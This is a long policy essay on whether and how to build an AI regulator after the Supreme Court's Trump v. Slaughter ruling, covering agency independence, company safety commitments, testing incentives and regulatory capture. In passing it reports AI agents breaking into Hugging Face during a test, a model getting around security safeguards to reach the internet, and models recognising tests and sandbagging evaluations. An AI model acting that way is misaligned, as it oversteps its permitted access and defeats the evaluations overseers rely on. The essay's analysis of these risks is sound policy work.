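The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and Congress copied its design many times. Five commissioners run it, so no appointee decides alone. No more than three may belong to the same party. They serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a new president inherits most of them. Under the 1914 law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which lawyers call removal for cause.

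The other safeguards of an agency's independence depended on removal protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that without it, a president can get round the party limit by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), courts may also strike down party limits.

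The president always had considerable influence over these agencies. Presidents usually chose the chair, and the White House budget office could put pressure on an agency through its spending. Sotomayor accepted that the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next. But commissioners could vote against the president's wishes and keep their jobs.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The legal basis for this arrangement came from a dispute over the New Deal. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any of the causes the law allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts, so its members did not exercise the president's executive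 power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

Rebecca Slaughter's case had much the same facts. Trump nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her for a second term in 2024. In March 2025 Trump fired her and the other remaining Democrat, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered her reinstatement, citing *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended that order and then ruled against her 6–3.

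Chief Justice John Roberts based his argument on the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so officials must do most of the work. Roberts argued that these officials use the president's power, and that the president can answer to the people for their conduct only if free to dismiss them. He relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926). The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court, and the majority classed all three as executive power. Later cases had already narrowed *Humphrey's Executor*, and Roberts wrote that if anything more was left of it, "we overrule it".

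Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had settled it together for generations. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies structured like the FTC. She argued that responsiveness to the president is valuable, but so are stable government and impartial enforcement, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them.

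### Why the central bank kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a different majority of the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Court held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from removal without cause. It also held that the cause must be substantial, and that Cook had a right to learn the evidence against her and reply before losing her job. It did not decide whether the allegations, if proved, would justify removing her.

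The majority's reasons were mostly historical. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and had it run by directors who answered to private shareholders, because people would not trust money that politicians could manipulate. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. It also sets its own budget, and private banks own its regional branches. Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the governors' protection was unconstitutional. The other three dissenters objected, among other things, to how much the Court had decided at an early stage of the case.

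An AI regulator has no such predecessor. Sotomayor asked why the need to keep politics out of a decision should matter only for monetary policy, and the majority gave no general answer. Congress might try to extend the Federal Reserve's protection to AI regulation by giving the Fed that job. But in a footnote in *Cook*, the Court cautioned that it was not approving extra regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

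### What Congress can no longer promise

Because the Court decided only the FTC's case, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes only that Congress "likely" can no longer protect members of other commissions that exercise executive power from removal without cause. The majority's test covers any agency that carries out a law against private parties. It would almost certainly cover an AI regulator that wrote binding safety rules, fined companies or suspended models.

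Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission, and it votes 3 to 2 to suspend a model made by a company close to the president. The president could dismiss the three who voted to suspend it, leaving the two who opposed it. A president could also use the commission against a company that was out of favour. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that a disfavoured business might fend off one agency and then face several others, all under the same control.

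The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* matters less for the plans before Congress than it might seem to. The FRONTIER Act gives its main powers to an official in the Commerce Department, whom the president could dismiss even before the ruling. The government's AI testers also work in that department. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects the ruling to add only a little to presidential power.

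Presidents have been able to fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at will since 1988. They can also fire the heads of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies at will. Mark MacCarthy argues that custom has kept politicians out of the FDA's scientific decisions, but concedes that the current administration might ignore that custom.

### The designs still open

A president can misuse an AI regulator by making it target a company or by stopping it from acting against one. Most of the remaining safeguards work better against one kind of misuse than the other.

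Congress could require four of the five commissioners to agree before the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress can still impose this kind of rule. With three seats for the president's party, any action would need a vote from the other side, which would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company. But a president who wanted no regulation could fire two commissioners and leave the other three unable to act. If new models needed a licence, a commission without enough members could not approve them, so the president would have a reason to keep its seats filled.

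A federal AI regulator probably cannot have both power over companies and independence from the president. Expert boards that only investigate and advise have the best chance of keeping legal protection from presidential control. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and left room for bodies that only gather information. Congress could place an AI board alongside its audit office, outside the president's control, and have it publish its findings, but the board could not fine a company or stop a model. Giving it power to compel access to models might also put its independence at risk, since Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial disasters, among the agencies likely to come under presidential control.

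Licensed private evaluators would avoid part of that problem, because the president can't fire a private firm's staff. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the ruling eliminated one of the most popular proposals for governing AI, an independent federal agency, and so strengthened the case for outside evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and campaigns for this model, argues in Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that no federal agency was ever truly independent. He wants accredited verifiers to report to the government's AI testers, while officials keep the power to compel.

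Under that arrangement, a president could not easily change an evaluator's findings, but officials could ignore them. Officials would also control the licences, and could hint that a strict evaluator might lose its licence. The evaluator would still depend on its clients for income, so Congress would have reduced political pressure but not commercial pressure.

Courts are better at protecting companies from unfair punishment than at protecting the public from a regulator that doesn't act. If the regulator suspended a company for political reasons, the company could sue in federal court, where judges serve for life. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), some civil penalties also require a jury trial. But judges seldom intervene when officials decide not to act, and the majority in *Slaughter* repeated that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. Anyone suing to force the regulator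 to act would usually have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the danger is a disaster that hasn't happened.

State regulators are the strongest check on a president who does nothing. The ruling rests on the federal president's powers, so it doesn't let the White House dismiss state officials. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's frontier AI law, is elected separately from the governor and doesn't answer to the governor. But Congress could still override state laws, and states have no access to the classified information that some tests need.

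A duty to report to Congress makes it harder to bury a finding. It works best when private evaluators send their reports straight to congressional committees, since a president could dismiss an agency head who wrote too frankly. To act on a finding, Congress would have to hold hearings, withhold money or pass a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision on its own.

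Separate funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire its director at will. In 2025 Trump's acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to request the next instalment of funding. An AI regulator funded by a levy on developers would have the same weakness.

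Protections for career staff would help an AI regulator keep its testers when governments change, but those protections are under pressure. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule exempts tens of thousands more federal posts from the usual protections, and Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning could extend to the civil service. Even if it doesn't, the National Law Review points out that a president can tell an agency head to remove a subordinate and fire the head for refusing.

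Congress has an advantage with AI because, unlike with older agencies, it has not yet handed over the powers. Gorsuch described a ratchet in which a simple majority can give a president power, but taking it back may need enough votes to overcome a veto. If an AI law expired after four years, the president would need Congress to renew it, but a deadlocked Congress could let safety rules lapse.

### Brussels and London

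The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its independence has no separate legal protection. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which keeps the office at some distance from any one country's politics. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and EU judges can cancel or change its fines. However, the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and proposes changes to the law it enforces. In November 2025 it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act.

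European law protects some other regulators from removal. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken the law by cutting short its data protection supervisor's term. An AI regulator with the same protection would be more independent than the AI Office or any regulator Congress can now create.

In Britain, no constitutional rule stops Parliament from protecting a regulator's head from dismissal. For example, the King can dismiss the head of the data protection regulator only if both Houses ask. But ministers appoint the leaders of most regulators and control or limit their budgets, and a government with a majority can change the law. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth, and temporarily appointed a former head of Amazon's British business. The AI Security Institute has even less protection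 because it is part of a government department.

### Experts or voters?

Roberts argues for presidential control because people need to know whom to blame "and whom to fire". A commission that nobody can dismiss might block a useful medical model, or approve a dangerous one, and voters would have no way to respond. The majority also cited Kagan, who argued in a 2001 article, before she joined the Court, that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Companies could then lobby a few committee members instead of the White House.

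Elections are a weak check on AI policy because few voters choose a president based on it. Trump can't run for president again, so voters could punish only his party. Gorsuch agreed that officials should answer to voters, but wrote that this "cannot be the only thing".

The case for an independent regulator is strongest when a decision brings benefits now and harm later. Central banks are independent because a president can gain from low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to a successor. AI creates a similar temptation, since a launch brings investment immediately while a hidden flaw may do harm years later. But an independent AI regulator would be harder for the public to judge than a central bank, because economists can measure inflation every month and nobody can measure a catastrophe that a regulator prevented. It could be too strict or too lax for years before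 anyone could prove it.

Some of the questions a regulator faces are technical, such as whether a model can switch off its own monitoring, and political pressure can only make the answers worse. Others are about values, such as whether a 2% chance of disaster is worth faster medical research, and experts have no better claim than voters to decide those. It therefore makes sense to insulate the people who test models and publish the results from political pressure, and to leave the final decision with officials whom voters can remove. The Court's ruling still allows most of this arrangement, though it fails if a president ignores the findings and too few voters care.

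### Which independence do people want?

Americans who tell pollsters they want independent checks probably mean independence from the companies, since that is what the questions usually describe. They may also care about independence from the president. Few voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll wanted the president to regulate AI, and Democrats were less favourable than Republicans towards government testers under Trump. In Britain, where distrust of the government is common, more people may also want independence from ministers.

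Pollsters have not asked who should be able to fire a regulator's head, and the answers might depend on who was in power. American voters support reviewing AI the way the FDA reviews new drugs, and a president can fire the FDA's head. This suggests that many voters have no firm view on whether a president should have that authority. Many of them might accept a federal AI regulator whose head the president could fire at will, and object only when a president overruled one of its safety findings.

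## What is the case for an independent regulator?

Congress can probably no longer create an AI regulator that has power over companies and is also independent of the president. Supporters therefore have to show that a regulator lacking either the power or the independence would still do better than companies checking themselves. Some of their arguments justify only a right to inspect the companies, while others justify a power to fine them or stop a model.

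### Companies judge products they profit from

A company earns money by releasing a model, but people outside the company bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. Its managers therefore have a reason to treat a doubtful model as safe. This matters even if they are honest, because the evidence is often unclear. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Someone has to judge such cases, and at present that person usually works for the developer.

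According to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, no other sector lets private companies assess the risks of their own products and decide for themselves whether to release them. That is an exaggeration, since American carmakers certify their own cars, but they do so against federal standards, and a federal agency can order a recall. Developers of frontier models mostly write the standards they use to assess their own models.

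The companies' record on those standards is mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March without a safety report. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments.

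OpenAI's safety framework requires special protections against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had written the rule, decided whether it applied and explained what it meant. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether the company had properly implemented such protections for models it used internally.

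From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous ability. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, promising instead a public risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note that one of the company's own reasons for the change was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

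Williams and Freund at first criticised the change but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and they doubted that it would ever have honoured the pause. They consider an honest policy better than a promise that a company won't keep. But they write that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

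None of these episodes shows that a late report or a dropped promise hurt anybody. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster could make them lose customers, staff and perhaps the whole business. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cyberattacks it might enable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the first stage of training its next one until at least January.

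In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful companies can pull the others along in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi answers that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

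The Race to the Top probably works for practices that recruits and customers can see. It is less likely to work for a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, because a company can neglect such a safeguard for years without outsiders noticing. Voluntary restraint also lasts only as long as the company chooses.

### The cost of testing alone

Even managers who care about safety may cut corners if they expect their rivals to do so. In an invented example, two companies share a market worth 10, and each decides whether to run thorough safety tests. If both test or both skip, they split the market evenly. If only one skips, it releases sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. A company that skips also loses an expected 1 from damage such as lawsuits and lost customers. Each cell in the table gives the first company's result, then its rival's.

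| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Company skips** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

A company does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 by skipping and 5 by testing if the rival tests, and 4 by skipping and 2 by testing if the rival skips. So both skip and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had tested. If each decision to skip also causes an expected 3 in damage to other people, the total expected loss is 8, of which the companies bear only 2.

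Skipping always gains a company 2, so any penalty above 2 makes skipping the worse choice. The penalty must be larger if companies might escape it. If a regulator catches one in four companies that skip, the fine must exceed 8. If companies also expect the president to have half of those cases dropped, it must exceed 16. A regulator whose cases politicians can't stop could therefore deter skipping with fines half as large.

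Courts could have the same effect as a regulator if they made companies that skip testing pay for more of the harm, because testing becomes the better choice once a company's own expected damage from skipping it exceeds 3. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to classify AI systems as products, which would make it easier to sue over the harm they cause. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so lawsuits deter too little when the possible harm is enormous.

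Companies could also cooperate without an outside penalty if they expect to compete repeatedly. Suppose both test until one skips, after which neither tests again. The company that skips gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. Testing is at least as good for a company as skipping if it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. But each company also has to notice when the other skips, which is hard if the tests are secret. And if AI systems begin designing their own successors, one company might gain a lead so large that later rounds hardly matter.

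AI developers have also described competition as an obstacle to caution. Anthropic's revised policy attributed the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if careful companies paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed and announces the adjustment publicly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators.

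The events of September 2026 also fit the example, in which both companies would prefer 5 each to 4 each and would welcome a rule that bound them both. At a staff meeting before Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The day after the essay, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work, as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

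The companies' next actions fit the example less well. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic delayed training in November, though no incident prompted it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. In the example, a company that tests while its rival skips testing gets 2, but would get 4 by skipping too. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without a guarantee that Google would follow, so they must value something the example leaves out, such as their reputation or the danger to themselves.

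Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step, so the difference may partly reflect caution about a new procedure. But it also suggests that competition limits how careful a company will be on its own.

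AI companies may not be able to slow down by agreement, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. The Business Times reported that nobody knew whether enforcers would allow a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support. A regulator could lawfully set one limit for every company in its own country, but Chinese companies would be free to continue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the established companies would benefit from such limits. That may be true, but the limits could still prevent a race that harms the public.

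### What outsiders can't see

On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. They accused the company of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe, and said they intended to take "decisive action". They are among the most powerful law enforcement officials in their states, yet they had to describe OpenAI's supposedly isolated test "based on public reporting", using only what journalists and the company had made public.

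Outsiders see even less of models that a company uses internally, and Williams and Freund point out that such models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. When they wrote, Anthropic was the only frontier company that explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its internal models. But Anthropic itself decides what to remove from its published risk reports. An outside reviewer has to check the removals only if the model is exceptionally capable and Anthropic considers the cuts significant.

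Customers have a similar problem. Parker writes that organisations buying AI can't get "under the bonnet" of the models, and that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from company policies because the legal issues are so unpredictable. Insurers price risk for a living, so their reluctance suggests that the available information is poor.

The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies would fill much of this gap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and obstructing a federal bank examination is a crime, whereas an AI company that has invited evaluators in can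 ask them to leave.

Access alone would not let a regulator determine whether a model is safe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the knowledge to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not determine how much biological risk they posed. Its laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

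The summer's breaches suggest that closer inspection still helps. Anthropic and Meta had complete access to their own records but did not discover their breaches until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to check. A regulator with a right to inspect could prompt such checks before an accident. This argument supports compulsory reporting and inspection, which are weaker powers than approving or blocking models.

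### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of an AI regulator often point out that governments already license several dangerous technologies. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and recommends a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

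American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Regulators deserve only part of the credit, because engines and navigation also improved, and airlines lose passengers after a crash. But regulators ensure that every serious accident is investigated and that the rules then change for everyone.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator delegating much of its checking to the manufacturer, as the FAA had done. American law lets the agency authorise a company's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. It added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after that sensor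 gave false readings, and 346 people died.

The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how checks on the plane failed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and responded reported undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve such employees individually.

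Private AI evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's delegates if they worked for separate firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. But a separate firm can still depend on its client. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A regulator may also not receive information it has a legal right to, as when the FAA never received the 737 MAX simulator result.

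Medicine provides a clear example of a government reviewer stopping a harmful product. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had 60 days to object before approval became automatic. Despite pressure from the company, she repeatedly judged the safety evidence incomplete, and the drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

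Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses this model to argue that AI companies should experiment freely in their laboratories and face strict tests only before release. The weakness of that idea is that an AI agent, unlike a drug, may escape the laboratory before it is released. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released.

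Amodei puts the typical regulatory process for a drug at seven to eight years, during which several generations of AI models are released and replaced. A drug also behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well only when tested.

The US Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear energy and regulate its safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974, Congress separated the two jobs and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US government's AI testers work in the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, and Britain's work in a department that promotes AI use. By the standard Congress applied to nuclear power, neither group should be in a department with that role.

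Anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them to another country within hours, whereas a nuclear plant stays where it is. Researchers also can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, while nuclear engineers understand the physics of an accident. Officials can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded the way they can ground an aircraft. Checks before release therefore matter more for downloadable models than for those that run only on a company's servers, which the company can switch off.

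### Would rules make people use AI more?

Parker argues that making AI "safe before sale" is the faster way to win public confidence and therefore wider use. In a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a large majority of British family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. Many police forces have put off using newer biometric tools for similar reasons, and Britain's AI minister has said that ethical concerns are a major barrier for business leaders.

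*What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 British adults by the Tony Blair Institute and the polling firm Ipsos. Lack of trust in AI content was the most common barrier to using it, at 38%. Among weekly users, 26% saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. The researchers call this a self-reinforcing spiral, in which people who trust AI use it more and come to trust it more as a result.

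This survey is weak evidence for a regulator. If using AI creates trust, companies could earn that trust by giving away good products. People who distrust AI content mostly worry about wrong or invented answers, and a regulator that prevented loss of control would not stop a chatbot from making up a legal case. More than half of British adults had also used generative AI within the previous year. Its use seems to have grown faster than that of the internet or personal computers, and it did so without an AI regulator.

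In Britain, 72% of people said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but feeling more comfortable may not lead them to use it more. For example, the EU requires official approval before anyone can sell genetically modified food, yet many European shoppers still avoid it.

The argument is stronger for professionals than for consumers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks little, but a doctor who relies on AI could harm a patient and face a lawsuit. Clear rules tell the doctor which tools are acceptable and who is responsible for an error. However, the regulators of medicine and policing could write such rules, so doctors' need for them doesn't show that a country needs a separate regulator for frontier models.

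A regulator might do more for adoption by preventing an accident that would turn people against AI. Gilbert and Zandermann warn of a "Fukushima moment", after the 2011 nuclear disaster in Japan. Germany responded to that disaster by announcing that it would close all its nuclear plants, which left it more dependent on fossil fuels. But Germany already regulated its own reactors strictly. Even if a British or American AI regulator did its job well, the public could still turn against AI after a disaster in a country without a regulator.

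## What is the case against one?

A person can accept that AI companies shouldn't judge their own products and still think a regulator would make matters worse. The oldest argument for this view is that regulators often end up serving the interests of the companies they regulate.

### Would the companies end up running it?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and run "primarily for its benefit". The favour an industry wants most is control over who may enter the market, because a licence keeps newcomers out, while a cash subsidy would attract them to share it. The board that licensed American airlines had not approved a new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and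 so competed with the trains. Each member of the public loses too little from such a rule to make fighting it worth the time and effort.

Safety rules can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. A compulsory audit costing $10 million would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 10% at a start-up with $100 million. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, sees this effect even in rules that may do good overall. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that large drug companies cope with the cost of proving a medicine safe much better than small ones, and that the banking rules of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close.

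The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is an example of regulation that helped the largest firms, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect faded by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some analysts link Google's praise of the GDPR as a template for AI rules to this effect.

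The current dispute is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes a post of 22 November 2026 in which LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that "open models would be made illegal". Amodei denies wanting a ban. He asked for safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" in a blog post quoted in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power*.

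That answer is incomplete, because the rule's effect depends on what a model must do to pass. The developer of an open model can't monitor its use, withdraw it, or stop people from removing its safeguards. If the test requires any of these, only companies with closed models can pass, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is, since people who see a model as a potential weapon will consider those requirements reasonable.

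Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. It refused to sign the petition against "premature restrictions" on open models, which came from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Nvidia profits when more people run their own models. LeCun was already making the charge of regulatory capture in 2023, when he worked for Meta (Gizmodo, *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, 2023).

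Lobbying records support a fear of capture, but mostly of a different kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and the gap comes from different accounting methods. OpenAI lobbied on subjects including cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight, and protection from competition law when rivals share information. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says the effort is "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry.

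Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried chiefly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and seven named cultural capture through status. If companies mostly want weak rules, refusing to create a regulator gives them what they want without their having to capture one. Supporters of regulation can accept this argument and still distrust the companies' enthusiasm for regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

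Stigler's theory also fits poorly with later events. According to an essay in ProMarket, within about a decade of its publication the United States scrapped much of the regulation he described, in airlines and trucking among other industries, and passed extensive consumer and environmental laws that business had not asked for. His statistical evidence came from two short case studies. His own paper shows that politics can help small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

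Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries less about technology companies capturing an AI regulator than about the industries that AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, however, could all lobby a single powerful regulator, for instance to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball would leave such conflicts to elected legislators. A law that confines the regulator to a few catastrophic risks would reduce this danger, because officials would have no power to grant such requests.

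### Nobody has a test for control

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new model is safe. Its staff run 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts, and the model behaves properly every time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what that result is worth. The method compares a worse model, which fails a share *p*₁ of the time, with a better one, which fails a smaller share *p*₀. After *n* clean tests, the odds that officials are looking at the worse model change by this factor:

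Λ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

If the worse model fails once in 100 tries and the better one once in 200, Λ is about 0.07. An official who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is the worse one at 7%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, and the same clean result lowers the chance from 50% to 44%. If they are one in a million and one in two million, lowering the chance to 33% would take about 1.4 million clean tests. Failure rates this low still matter, because a model that handled a billion requests a day and failed once in a million would fail a thousand times a day.

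The formula also assumes that the tests are independent of one another. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts a policy of behaving well, that assumption fails, and further clean results add no evidence to the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, a pattern called sandbagging, and warns that tests before release can't anticipate every way a model might fail.

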